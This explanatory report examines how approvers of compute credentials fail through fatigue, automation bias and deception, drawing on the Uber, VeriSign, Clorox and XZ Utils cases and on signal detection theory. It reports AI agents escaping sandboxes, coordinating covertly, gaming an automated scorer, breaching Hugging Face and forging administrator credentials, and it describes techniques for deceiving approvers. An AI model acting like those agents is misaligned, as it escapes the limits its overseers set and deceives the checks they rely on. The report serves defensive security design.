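# Approval fatigue and deception of the people who issue compute credentials

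## How people approve and issue compute credentials

A compute credential is a key, token or certificate that lets its holder start jobs on a computing cluster, within a stated scope and for a stated time. Developers train large AI models on clusters of thousands of graphics processors (GPUs). Software issues many credentials by fixed rules. Some AI developers and computing centres leave part of the decision to a person, the approver, who reads the request and accepts or refuses it before software issues the credential. The requester may be an employee, a visiting scientist or an AI agent, which is a language model that uses software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision.

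A human approver can catch a request that satisfies every written rule and still makes no sense, but only if they examine the request and understand what it would grant. Researchers have published very little on the people who approve compute credentials, so most of the evidence about their likely mistakes comes from break-ins at companies, experiments on attention and automation, and recent studies of people who approve the actions of AI agents. How far this evidence applies to them depends on how the approval works in practice.

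### From request to expiry

In a hypothetical case, a research agent at an AI developer asks for 256 GPUs for 72 hours to rerun a failed experiment. The grant also includes write access to the company's shared model checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model that other teams train further. The approvers see 40 requests per working day.

The request has a purpose (rerun the failed experiment), a scope (256 GPUs and write access to the checkpoints) and a duration (72 hours). The computing comes to 18,432 GPU-hours, and an approver would probably notice that number. The write access doesn't add to it but may matter more, because an agent that can overwrite a shared checkpoint can alter models unrelated to its task. An approver who spent an entire eight-hour day on all 40 requests would have 12 minutes for each.

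If the approver agrees, an issuing system signs the credential. This is typically a certificate authority, a program that holds a secret signing key. It produces a certificate, a short file stating who the holder is, what they may use and when the permission ends, and adds a digital signature. Changing the file afterwards makes the signature invalid. The cluster checks the certificate before accepting the holder's work. Its scheduler then queues the jobs and assigns processors to them. The credential expires at the stated time unless someone revokes it earlier.

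*Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (Alam, Woods and colleagues, 2024) describes how credentials are issued at Isambard-AI, a British national supercomputer in Bristol. A staff member called the allocator creates a project, sets its resources and invites a principal investigator. The investigator invites researchers, who cannot invite anyone else. When a researcher wants to log in, a small program on their laptop submits a public key. An identity service confirms the researcher's identity through their university, a portal confirms that they belong to an active project, and the certificate authority signs the key. The resulting certificate gives the researcher access to a login node, where the scheduler runs, for a short session, after which they need a new certificate.

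Access at Bristol can end in several ways. Each project has a limit on time and resources, the investigator can remove a researcher, and a researcher who leaves the university can no longer log in. A kill switch, managed outside the Isambard team, cuts a suspect user's connection. A login server checks the certificate when a connection opens, so expiry alone blocks the next login but does not necessarily stop a job that is already running.

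At Bristol, people decide which projects and people to approve, and software signs every certificate after that. An allocator therefore makes relatively few decisions, each of which covers whatever the researcher runs until the project ends. In the invented case, a person decides on every grant, which gives tighter control but requires 40 decisions a day. (The agent's request would occupy nearly a twentieth of Isambard-AI's 5,448 GPU chips for three days.) Findings about people who face a stream of similar requests apply far more to the invented company than to Bristol.

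### Keeping the signing key away from agents

Offline issuance means issuing credentials from a system that AI agents cannot reach or operate. For example, staff might carry approved requests to a machine with no network connection and carry the signed credentials back. This is slow, so a developer would accept the delay only for important grants. Bristol instead runs its certificate authority in a public cloud, behind layers of authentication, in the only zone of its system that faces the internet. This suits a centre whose users log in from many institutions.

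Whoever controls the signing key can make any credential, with any scope and expiry date. Agents already seek out credentials. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes the AI developer Anthropic as saying that its model Opus 4.6 showed "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" during internal pilot use. Anthropic attributed such behaviour to the model trying to complete its task by any available means, and rated the overall risk as very low but not negligible.

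For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, assessed the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it found it plausible that these agents were both able and motivated to set up a small "rogue deployment", in which agents keep working on their own without any person knowing. Such a deployment needs processors to run on, and a compute credential is one way to get them.

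Offline issuance prevents theft of the signing key over the network and keeps agents from signing credentials themselves. However, an agent can still write the request that a person reads before signing, and the offline machine will sign whatever that person approves. Better protection of the key therefore makes the outcome depend more on the approver's judgement. Offline issuance also doesn't stop an agent from finding a valid credential that someone else left exposed or exploiting a flaw in the cluster's software.

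### What organisations say they require

The usual safeguard for that judgement is multi-party authorization, which grants access only when at least one person other than the requester agrees. This involves at least two people when the requester is human, but an AI agent's request needs only one approver, who may be the only person to see it.

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) was an early public call for AI companies to require a second person's approval for access to critical systems. Under the design it described, nobody has persistent access to critical production systems, and staff must ask a coworker for time-limited access and give a business justification. Anthropic compared this to a vault that opens only when two people bring two keys. It recommended the design for all systems used to develop, train, host or deploy frontier models, which would include training clusters.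 At the time, Anthropic was still putting the controls in place.

Two years later, the company gave a more exact but narrower description. In its May 2025 report on ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards for its more capable models, Anthropic explains its two-party control over model weights (a model's trained numerical parameters). An employee who needs access to the weights must authenticate with a physical security key, state a justification and get a second party's authorization at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic says it aims to make a single compromised account less likely to expose the weights.

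This control covers employees and weights, not requests for compute. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard also excludes "sophisticated insiders", a term that includes anyone who can request time-limited access to systems that process model weights. Under the standard, Anthropic therefore commits to protecting against an outsider who has stolen an employee's account, but not against a legitimate requester who argues for a grant that should be refused. The research agent in the invented case is in roughly the same position as that requester.

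OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document written to meet Californian and European law, lists multi-party approval as an example control for unreleased model weights, along with multi-factor authentication and detailed logging. The framework does not explain who the approvers are or what they see, and it does not apply the control to compute requests.

The most demanding rules exist only as a draft. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a developer would need to withstand the best-resourced state attackers. It would require two authorized people to approve privileged operations. Each organisation would choose which operations need this approval, with emphasis on those that touch the most sensitive models or the cryptographic keys protecting them. For operations on weights, one of the two people must hold the highest of five internal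 clearance levels. The draft also repeats advice from the American standards agency NIST to rotate the people who share this duty, so that they are less likely to collude.

The same draft would put development and training on an air-gapped network, one with no connection to the outside. The air gap keeps outsiders away from the cluster, but the agents that write and run experiments work inside it, in confined environments with limited privileges. An issuing system on that network could still be within their reach, so an air gap is not the same as offline issuance. Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, as a kind of insider threat, but have not yet included measures specific to such models.

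Documents from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the SL5 draft, all call for a second person's approval. None gives a figure for how many requests that person may handle in a day or how long each should take. Such a rule guarantees that two people make a decision, but whether both examine the request is an empirical question.

### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents gained administrator control of a cluster at OpenAI without asking an approver. The company was using an evaluation called ExploitGym to test how well its models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities, with some safeguards off so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents were supposed to work in sandboxes, closed environments without internet access. They began leaving messages for one another in an internal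 service that supplied their software packages, and from 8 July they used a flaw in that service to reach the internet. There they found credentials that other people had accidentally exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Many of them had impossible tasks. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them.

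Later, on 19 July, agents in a separate test run on OpenAI's own systems found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in the package service. They used it to make themselves a new administrator credential, which the service accepted, and then took administrator control of a cluster. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the result as administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. Responders later removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. Wijk and colleagues did not examine this episode, so this account rests on OpenAI's own investigation.

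This incident makes a plain case for issuing credentials offline. The agents could reach the signing material, so they had no need to persuade anybody, and no amount of care by an approver would have made a difference. The incident is therefore poor evidence about how approvers are deceived. At least a fifth of the agents in Wijk and colleagues' sample showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, but wherever the investigators saw the reasoning behind this, the target was the automated scorer. OpenAI likewise found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers. The persuasion that occurred was between agents. Some acted as recruiters and pressed others to sacrifice their own tasks for experiments that would help the group.

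People made one decision that resembles an approval. On 27 June, before the break-in at Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning inside its research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. OpenAI does not report that any agent misled the staff. They may have expected this kind of activity from a test of hacking skill.

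OpenAI then paused many research workloads and reviewed each one to decide whether it could safely resume. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company isolated workloads more strongly and cut standing privileges, meaning access that stays in force even when no one is using it. With fewer standing privileges, a rogue agent can gain less access. Approvers may also have more work, since some people and agents who had permanent access will now have to request it each time.

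### Three ways an approval fails

Suppose the company ought to refuse the research agent's request, because rerunning the experiment does not require write access to the checkpoints. The request can still be granted in three ways.

An approver may grant a request for compute credentials without reading it. One cause is approval fatigue, the loss of scrutiny that comes with many repeated requests. For example, an approver who has seen thirty-four acceptable requests in a day may approve the thirty-fifth without looking. A deadline or indifference can have the same effect. The agent does not have to be clever or dishonest to get such an approval, because the approver does not read what it wrote.

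An approver may also rely on another check, such as a screening program that marked the request as low risk or a colleague who already signed. Psychologists use the term automation bias for following an automated recommendation, or treating the lack of a warning as clearance, instead of checking for oneself. But the program may have tested something else. If it compared the GPU-hours with the team's budget, its approval is not evidence about the checkpoints. The colleague may have signed because they believed somebody else would read the request properly. Approving a request without examining it is rubber-stamping, whether the approver was tired or trusted someone else to have examined it.

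In the remaining case, the approver reads every line of the request and is still deceived, perhaps because a summary mentions the GPUs and leaves out the write access. Security specialists use the term "social engineering" for deceiving or pressuring a person into granting access. Careful reading offers limited protection, because an approver could spend an hour on the request and still agree to it if everything on the screen came from the agent.

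An access log would probably show a name, a time and the word "approved" whichever failure occurred, so a company that finds a bad grant may not be able to tell what caused it. But the remedies differ. Cutting requests from 40 to 10 a day would help an approver who has stopped reading but do little for one who reads carefully and believes a false statement. The failures also make each other more likely, since an approver with 12 minutes or less per request has good reason to trust a program's verdict or a well-written summary.

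## How attackers have obtained approvals: the Uber breach and other cases

In September 2022 an intruder entered Uber's internal systems after a contractor accepted a login request on a phone. The intruder's earlier requests had failed. Either the contractor lost patience with the requests or somebody gave the contractor a reason to accept. The difference matters when designing an approval process, because a measure that prevents one may not prevent the other.

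### Approving a login by phone

If a login requires only a password, anyone who steals the password can get in. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) therefore requires a second kind of proof, often possession of a particular phone. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) explains the version that uses push notifications in *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022). After the user enters a username and password, the organisation's login system sends a notification to an app on the user's phone, and the user presses "approve" to get in.

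An intruder who has the password can trigger the same notification as often as they like. CISA warns of hundreds of prompts in a short time, which security specialists call push flooding, push bombing or MFA fatigue. Some users approve a prompt by accident, some do it to stop the notifications, and some assume that one of the prompts must be genuine. Someone who accepts a prompt at one in the morning to get some sleep may know that something is wrong. "MFA fatigue" is therefore a wider term than approval fatigue, which means a loss of scrutiny.

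Approving a genuine login prompt takes very little effort. *DuoLungo* (2026), a study of 2,559 people who used the Duo login app at the University of California, Irvine, found that a push approval took nearly 8 seconds on average. That is enough time because users only need to know whether they just tried to log in. Uber's contractor knew this for every prompt. An approver who reads a research agent's request for 256 GPUs has to find out whether the agent needs them, which is much harder. Login attacks are therefore good evidence about people who approve without thinking or who believe a false explanation, but much weaker evidence about how well a careful person judges a difficult request.

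### What happened at Uber

The main first-hand account is Uber's *Security update* (2022), which the company expanded on 19 September while it was still investigating. The person who claimed responsibility gave journalists and security researchers a more vivid version, and that person is the only source for several of the best-known details.

Before sending the first approval prompt, the intruder needed the contractor's password. Uber thought it likely that the intruder had bought it on the dark web after malware infected the contractor's own device. But according to Fortune (2022), the self-described attacker told the New York Times that he had posed as IT staff and talked a worker into providing a password. Uber had neither confirmed nor denied this when Fortune reported it.

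The intruder then tried repeatedly to log in. Each attempt sent the contractor an approval request, which at first kept the intruder out. Uber does not say how many requests there were, or whether the contractor denied them or did not respond. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Uber hacked by teen who annoyed employee into logging them in*, the attacker claimed to have kept sending them for more than an hour.

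The attacker said he then messaged the contractor on WhatsApp, posing as an Uber IT worker, and told the contractor to grant him access. Vice's *The Uber Hack Shows Push Notification 2FA Has a Downside* reports his account, based on a screenshot of a conversation between him and a security expert. Uber's update does not mention WhatsApp. Dark Reading's *Uber: Lapsus$ Targeted External Contractor With MFA Bombing Attack* includes the message in its summary of Uber's statement without giving a source, so the claim reads like Uber's own finding.

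In both versions, the contractor eventually accepted a request and the intruder logged in. Uber says the intruder then got into several other employees' accounts and through them gained higher permissions in tools including G-Suite and Slack. The intruder posted a message to the whole company and changed a network setting so that some internal sites displayed a graphic image. They downloaded some Slack messages, and accessed or downloaded information from a tool the finance team used for invoices. Uber found no sign that the intruder had changed its code or reached the systems that run its apps or the databases that hold card numbers and trip histories.

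According to Cluley's *Uber's hacker irritated his way into its network, stole internal documents*, the attacker also said he had scanned Uber's internal network and found a script containing an administrator's password for a system that manages privileged accounts. He said this password helped him get into many other systems. Uber's update does not confirm this account. If it is true, the contractor's one approval gave the attacker far more than the contractor's own access. A compute credential can also lead to wider access if it admits its holder to a network where other credentials are exposed, as OpenAI's agents showed in July 2026.

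Uber reset passwords, replaced the keys to many internal services, froze its code and made employees log in again to use internal tools. It put its loss at around $2.8 million, Insurance Journal (2023) reported from the London trial of Arion Kurtaj, a teenage member of the extortion group Lapsus$. The jury found that Kurtaj had carried out the attack, but it was asked only whether he had done what the prosecution alleged, because doctors had judged him unfit to stand trial (BBC, *Lapsus$: GTA 6 hacker handed indefinite hospital order*). He did not appear in court to give evidence, according to the City of London Police, so nobody could question him there about the WhatsApp message.

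### Fatigue or deception

According to Uber, the contractor received repeated prompts and eventually accepted one. Fatigue could explain this, but so could an accidental tap or the contractor mistaking a prompt for a genuine one. In the attacker's account, deception was decisive, because more than an hour of prompts had failed before the attacker contacted the contractor posing as IT support.

The prompts would still have mattered in that version, because they created the problem that the attacker offered to end. According to The Jerusalem Post, the attacker said he had told the contractor that the prompts would stop once the contractor accepted one. His message supplied a pretext, which is a false story that gives the target a reason to comply. The apparent authority of the IT department made the story easier to believe.

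The hacker was boasting to researchers and had reason to exaggerate, but the story has some independent support. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023), by a panel the US government set up to study major incidents, describes push flooding as one of these groups' techniques. It adds that "in a few cases" attackers posed as help-desk staff in chat messages and encouraged employees to approve the prompts. The WhatsApp message therefore matches a known technique of these groups, and the contractor at Uber may well have been both worn down and misled.

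### The arithmetic of repeated prompts

A simple formula explains why an intruder might keep trying. Suppose a person accepts each fraudulent prompt with probability p, and that each decision is independent of the others. The person refuses one prompt with probability 1 − p and refuses all of n prompts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that they accept at least one is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

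If p is 1%, the chance is 18% for 20 prompts and 63% for 100. It passes one half at the 69th prompt.

The 1% has some basis in *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* (Weinert, 2022), in which Microsoft's director of identity security wrote that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try. A request is simple if the user can accept it without copying anything from the login screen. Weinert does not describe how Microsoft measured this, and the figure covers only the first prompt. Applying it to the hundredth prompt requires two unlikely assumptions, that all users are equally likely to give in and that this likelihood stays the same as the prompts continue.

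People differ in how likely they are to accept a prompt. The table shows three hypothetical groups of users. In each, 1% accept the first prompt on average, so Microsoft's figure is consistent with all three.

| Number of prompts | Everyone accepts each prompt with a chance of 1% | Half accept each with a chance of 2%, half never accept | One person in 100 always accepts, the rest never do |
|---|---|---|---|
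| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| 20 | 18% | 17% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% | 1% |

In the last group, repeated prompts don't help the intruder, because everyone who will ever accept does so at the first prompt. More generally, if some people are consistently more likely to accept than others, applying the simple formula to their average chance of accepting overstates the share who eventually accept. This is because the people still refusing after 50 prompts are mostly those who were unlikely to accept in the first place.

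A person's chance of accepting may also change from one prompt to the next, rising with annoyance or falling with suspicion. If it rises, the simple formula understates the danger because it assumes a constant chance. For example, if the chance starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point with every prompt, 43% of people will have accepted by the tenth, compared with 10% if it stays at 1%. A well-timed message from "IT support" could raise it much more sharply.

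Data on real attacks suggest that users who accept a fraudulent request more often do so early than after many requests have worn them down. Cisco Talos' *How are attackers trying to bypass MFA* analyses 15,000 push attacks on businesses between June 2023 and May 2024. Users accepted 5% of them. Most of those who accepted had received between one and five requests, and very few had received 20 to 50. If intruders had routinely sent 100 requests, each with a 1% chance of being accepted, only about 8% of the users who accepted would have done so within the first five.

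But intruders seldom seem to send 100 prompts. Cisco Talos infers that they try a few and move on to the next person, so the data provide little evidence of how someone who has already refused five times would respond to a long flood. In the United States the attacks peaked between 8 and 9 a.m. Eastern time, when many people are logging in for the day. They can easily mistake a prompt that arrives then for one triggered by their own login, so many of the acceptances that the industry attributes to fatigue may involve hardly any.

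When few attempts succeed, trying many people is also more reliable than prompting one person repeatedly, because different people's decisions are closer to independent than one person's successive decisions. IT Brew's *Push notification attacks are up but so is MFA adoption* (2024) reports that Microsoft counted about 6,000 fatigue attempts a day between mid-2022 and mid-2023. If only 1% succeeded, attackers would get 60 approvals a day without having to wear anyone down.

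Something similar could happen with compute credentials if a refused request can go to another approver. If each of ten approvers independently has a 5% chance of wrongly granting a request, a requester who can try them all has a 40% chance of success. Capping the number of requests would lower that chance. A simpler step is to show each approver any earlier refusals. CISA similarly advises organisations to investigate denied login prompts, because a denial may mean that someone else has the user's password. An unanswered prompt is harder to interpret. *DuoLungo* reports that 4.35% of authentications failed because the user did not complete the Duo step, with no attack involved.

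### Number matching and hardware keys

Number matching prevents users from approving a prompt blindly. The login screen displays a number, which the user must type into the phone app to complete the login. Someone who isn't looking at that screen doesn't know the number, so tapping the prompt out of irritation doesn't approve the login. Each attempt also produces a new number, so sending a long series of prompts is pointless. In the formula, p falls close to zero unless the intruder finds a way to give the user the number.

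Weinert says that number matching, combined with showing the login's location and the app involved, eliminated fatigue attacks wherever Microsoft studied it in live customer environments. This is a strong claim from the product's maker, made without figures. It is believable for attacks that consist only of prompts because, as Weinert points out, an intruder would now have to send the number to the user by a separate channel. If the Uber attacker's story is true, he already had such a channel in WhatsApp. A contractor who trusted "IT support" enough to accept a prompt might also have typed in a number, although the extra step would have given the contractor another chance to become suspicious.

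CISA therefore treats number matching as an interim measure. CISA's *Implementing Phishing-Resistant MFA* (2022) rates it as resistant to push bombing but vulnerable to phishing, in which a fake login page collects what the user types. CISA ranks phishing-resistant methods highest, and the most widely available of these follows an open standard called FIDO. A small physical key, or a chip inside a phone or laptop, signs a challenge from the website. The signature is valid only for that site's address, so the real site will reject a signature obtained by a fake one. The user receives no remote prompt, so an intruder cannot flood them with approval requests. In 2023, the Cyber Safety Review Board urged organisations to move to phishing-resistant methods.

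Intruders have looked for ways around the approval prompt. Cisco Talos describes criminal services that place a server between the user and the real site, wait for the user to approve the login, and then steal the resulting session. Other intruders persuade an IT department to register the intruder's phone as the employee's. *Analyzing Multi-Factor Authentication Through Cryptographic Security Properties* (2026) examines whether login systems tie an approval to one session and reject it once it is out of date. It cites earlier attacks that succeeded against push-based logins despite strong cryptography, because they exploited how the systems were built and how users interacted with them.

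A company should give hardware keys to the people who approve its compute credentials, since an intruder who can log in as an approver doesn't need to deceive one. CISA suggests help desks and system administrators as possible groups to equip first. Hardware keys only verify who is logging in, so approvers still have to judge whether someone else's request is justified. The research agent in the invented case could authenticate correctly and still ask for write access to checkpoints that its experiment doesn't need.

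Cases in which one person grants a right to another are more relevant evidence for that kind of decision. These cases became public because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often people in these jobs refuse a bad request.

### Certificates in Microsoft's name

The nearest parallel to a compute credential is a code-signing certificate, which lets a software publisher sign its programs so that users can see who made them. On 29 and 30 January 2001, the certificate authority VeriSign issued two of these to a person who falsely claimed to work for Microsoft, according to an advisory from the computer emergency team CERT. Microsoft's *Erroneous VeriSign-Issued Digital Certificates Pose Spoofing Hazard* (2001) warned that the holder could sign programs as "Microsoft Corporation".

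VeriSign issued the certificates itself, so the applicant did not need to steal its signing key. The certificates were genuine except that they named the wrong owner. CERT noted that users would generally see a warning before a program signed with one of them ran, but would have no obvious reason to doubt the certificate. VeriSign was supposed to establish that the applicant represented Microsoft. In IT World Canada's *VeriSign issues false Microsoft digital certificates*, Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, blamed VeriSign for not following proper procedures. If he was right, VeriSign failed to carry out a check, and the applicant's pretext may not have needed to be very good.

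VeriSign found the mistake itself in an audit about six weeks later. It revoked both certificates, but this had little practical effect at first. Browsers check a published list to see whether a certificate has been revoked, and these two certificates did not contain the list's address, as ITPro Today's *Erroneous VeriSign-Issued Digital Certificates* explains. Microsoft had to release a software update that rejected them. Microsoft's *Response to Inaccurate Crypto-Gram Article on VeriSign Certificates* says the company warned customers within days of hearing from VeriSign and delivered the update less than a week later. At the time of the first warnings, Microsoft knew of no misuse and the FBI had been asked to investigate, according to a report on the mailing list Information Security News.

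Offline issuance would not prevent the same error at a compute cluster. An audit after six weeks would come too late to stop the misuse of a credential that lasts 72 hours, though it could help people learn from the mistake. Revocation works only if the cluster checks for it, preferably while a job is running.

### Password resets at Clorox

Cognizant, an IT services company, ran the service desk of Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, from 2013 to 2023 and could reset employees' passwords and MFA. In a lawsuit filed in California in July 2025, Clorox alleges that an intruder phoned the desk in August 2023, posed as an employee and received working credentials.

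Clorox says it required staff to verify callers through an internal system called MyID and to notify the relevant people after any reset, according to Today's General Counsel's *Clorox Sues Cognizant After Hack Exposes Lapses in Identity Verification*. The complaint alleges that the caller got past all identity checks twice in one day. Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025) quotes the complaint as saying that Cognizant "was not duped by any elaborate ploy". Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) reports that partial transcripts in the complaint allegedly show staff resetting passwords without asking even for an employee number or a manager's name.

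Cognizant disputes that it was to blame, saying Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, which it performed reasonably. It added, in a statement to CRN (*Clorox Sues Cognizant For Allegedly Providing Network Credentials Without Authentication*), that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity, and it called the company's internal defences inept. In March 2026 a judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the $380 million suit go ahead (Atkins, 2026, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*).

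If Clorox's version is right, this was mostly rubber-stamping, because the staff did not test the caller's false story. A written rule required the MyID check, but staff could apparently reset a password without it. Software that blocked the reset until the check succeeded would have prevented this. The notification rule provided a second chance to catch the attack, since an employee who learns of a reset they did not request can report it. Compute approvers can skip their rules just as easily if the issuing system does not enforce them.

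Help desks are also under pressure to approve requests. Most callers are genuine, and refusing one of them keeps a colleague from working, while the harm from a mistaken reset comes later and falls on someone else. An approver whose refusals delay experiments faces similar pressure.

Asking callers more questions would help only up to a point, because an attacker who has researched the answers may sound more trustworthy than a real employee who has forgotten them. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that attackers researched their targets and used what they learned, including answers to security questions, to persuade support desks to reset accounts.

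The Board's review also describes how attackers exploited urgency. American law allows service providers to give customer data to the authorities without the usual legal process when lives are at risk. Some members of Lapsus$ and similar groups sent fake emergency requests in the name of law enforcement to obtain such data. Security researchers were tracking at least 112 internet domains that attackers had used for this, some of which belonged to real police agencies. The sender appeared to have a right to the data, and the supposed emergency gave the provider a reason not to wait. Any fast route for urgent compute requests would attract the same abuse unless someone confirms the emergency through a channel that the requester did not supply.

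### Years of trust-building at XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free compression program that comes with most Linux systems. For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending small, useful improvements. During the spring and summer of 2022, accounts that appeared to belong to other people complained on the project's mailing list that work was too slow and called for a new maintainer. Collin replied that his capacity was limited and that the project was an unpaid hobby. He gave Jia Tan a growing role, and by early 2023 Jia Tan could change the code directly and publish new versions.

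In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version of XZ Utils with a hidden backdoor. It would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on affected machines through SSH, the standard program for remote login. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test system were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published a warning on 29 March 2024. The backdoor had reached test editions of several Linux systems, but hardly any of the stable editions that most servers run.

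Collin had better evidence about the person he was trusting than VeriSign or Cognizant's help desk did. He had worked with Jia Tan for more than a year and could read each contribution, and the contributions were good. He did not know who Jia Tan was, but that is normal in volunteer projects, and a real name would not have revealed Jia Tan's intention. The complaints on the mailing list added some urgency and made handing over responsibility seem considerate. Many investigators believe the complainers were part of the scheme.

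Inspecting the finished release might have caught the backdoor. Jia Tan had disguised the harmful code as test data, and the instructions that activated it were in the downloadable package but not in the public source code that other developers would normally read. Linux distributors withdrew the affected versions, and Collin took back control and published a clean version. In April 2024, two foundations that support open-source software warned other projects to look out for similar approaches.

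A research agent inside an AI developer is more like Jia Tan than like the caller at Clorox. It does not have to pretend to be someone else, and it may have a long record of useful work by the time it makes a request that the approver should refuse. The approver should take that record into account, but it is weaker evidence about a request for much greater access, because most of the earlier requests probably gave the agent little opportunity to do harm. Collin also set no end date on Jia Tan's right to publish, and nobody else had to approve the release that contained the backdoor.

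## Why repeated approvals lose scrutiny

"Approval fatigue" covers at least four causes. An approver may have stopped noticing a familiar screen, learned to expect harmless requests, lost concentration, or run short of time. A redesigned screen could help someone who no longer notices the old one, but it would not help someone who is short of time.

The experiments on these causes come from browser warnings, searches for hidden objects and, since 2026, approvals of what AI coding agents do.

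### Habituation to a familiar screen

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to a signal they see repeatedly. In a 2018 paper, Anthony Vance, Bonnie Anderson and colleagues measured it by recording people's brain activity and eye movements as they viewed security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings fell with repetition and recovered only partly between days. It fell much less when the warning's appearance kept changing.

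The researchers then followed phone users for three weeks as they installed apps and saw permission requests. Users who saw the standard warnings heeded them less and less, while those whose warnings varied in appearance stayed more careful. Varying the screen makes people look again, but it doesn't help them judge whether a research agent needs write access to shared checkpoints.

People still heed some warnings that they see often. In 2013 Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analysed more than 25 million warnings in the browsers Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through about 10% of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing, but about 70% of Chrome's warnings about a site's security certificate. Certificate warnings are often false alarms, so users have some reason to dismiss them. The study compared kinds of warning and did not follow individuals over time, so it gives stronger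 evidence for the effects of design and content than for habituation.

### Why rare harmful requests get approved

People also miss things they rarely encounter. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools among other objects on a noisy background. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) lists later experiments with the same pattern, including searches for road hazards, weapons in luggage and tumours in mammograms.

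Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, explains how an approver's scrutiny can decline even when their eyesight and skill have not changed. Suppose each request leaves the approver with some level of suspicion. That level follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and its average is 0 for harmless requests and a higher value, d′, for harmful ones. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, d′, and it depends on the approver's skill and on what the request reveals. The decision threshold is the level of suspicion above which the approver refuses.

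A request with suspicion x is e^(d′x − d′²/2) times as likely to arise if the request is harmful as if it is harmless. An approver who wants to keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible should refuse when this ratio exceeds β:

β = (number of harmless requests for each harmful one) × (cost of a wrong refusal ÷ cost of a wrong approval)

Solving for x gives the best threshold:

threshold = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′

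If harmful requests become rarer, β rises and so does the threshold. The approver then needs more suspicion before refusing anything.

The table shows what an approver with the best threshold would do if sensitivity were 2 and one in 1,000 of the invented company's requests were harmful. At 40 requests a day, that is one harmful request every 25 working days. For comparison, the top row shows the case where half of all requests are harmful.

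| Harmful requests | Cost of a wrong approval, compared with a wrong refusal | Best threshold | Harmful requests refused (catch rate) | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | Equal | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Equal | 4.5 | 0.7% | Almost none |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 times as high | 2.2 | 44% | 1.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 times as high | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |

An approver who thinks refusing a harmless request is as bad as approving a harmful one will approve nearly everything, even when they aren't tired, and will make fewer mistakes overall than a stricter colleague. If approving a harmful request is 1,000 times as bad, the same approver should catch 84% of harmful requests, but only by refusing about six harmless ones a day. The company may well think that a corrupted checkpoint is 1,000 times worse than a delayed experiment. But the approver hears complaints about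 delays every week and may never hear about the checkpoint, so they will probably refuse fewer requests than the company would want.

Helping approvers tell harmful requests from harmless ones is better than demanding that they be stricter. If clearer requests doubled their sensitivity (d′) from 2 to 4, an approver who treats a wrong approval as 100 times worse than a wrong refusal would catch 92% of harmful requests and refuse about one harmless request a week.

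People's behaviour shifts in the direction the formula predicts, even though they don't calculate thresholds. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the threshold for reporting one rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while sensitivity hardly changed. Small studies tended to find larger shifts, so the true average may be lower.

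The shift was bigger when participants learned after every decision whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. In some classification tasks without feedback, people have shifted the other way, counting more things as targets. Compute approvers hear mostly about wrong refusals, which probably raises their threshold for refusing. However, the pooled experiments did not test this kind of feedback.

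One harmful request in 1,000 is rarer than the targets in most laboratory studies, but some illegal items in a luggage-screening game were similarly rare. Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from the game in *The ultra-rare-item effect*. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players had less practice at recognising the rarest items, which may account for some of the gap.

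### Losing concentration and running out of time

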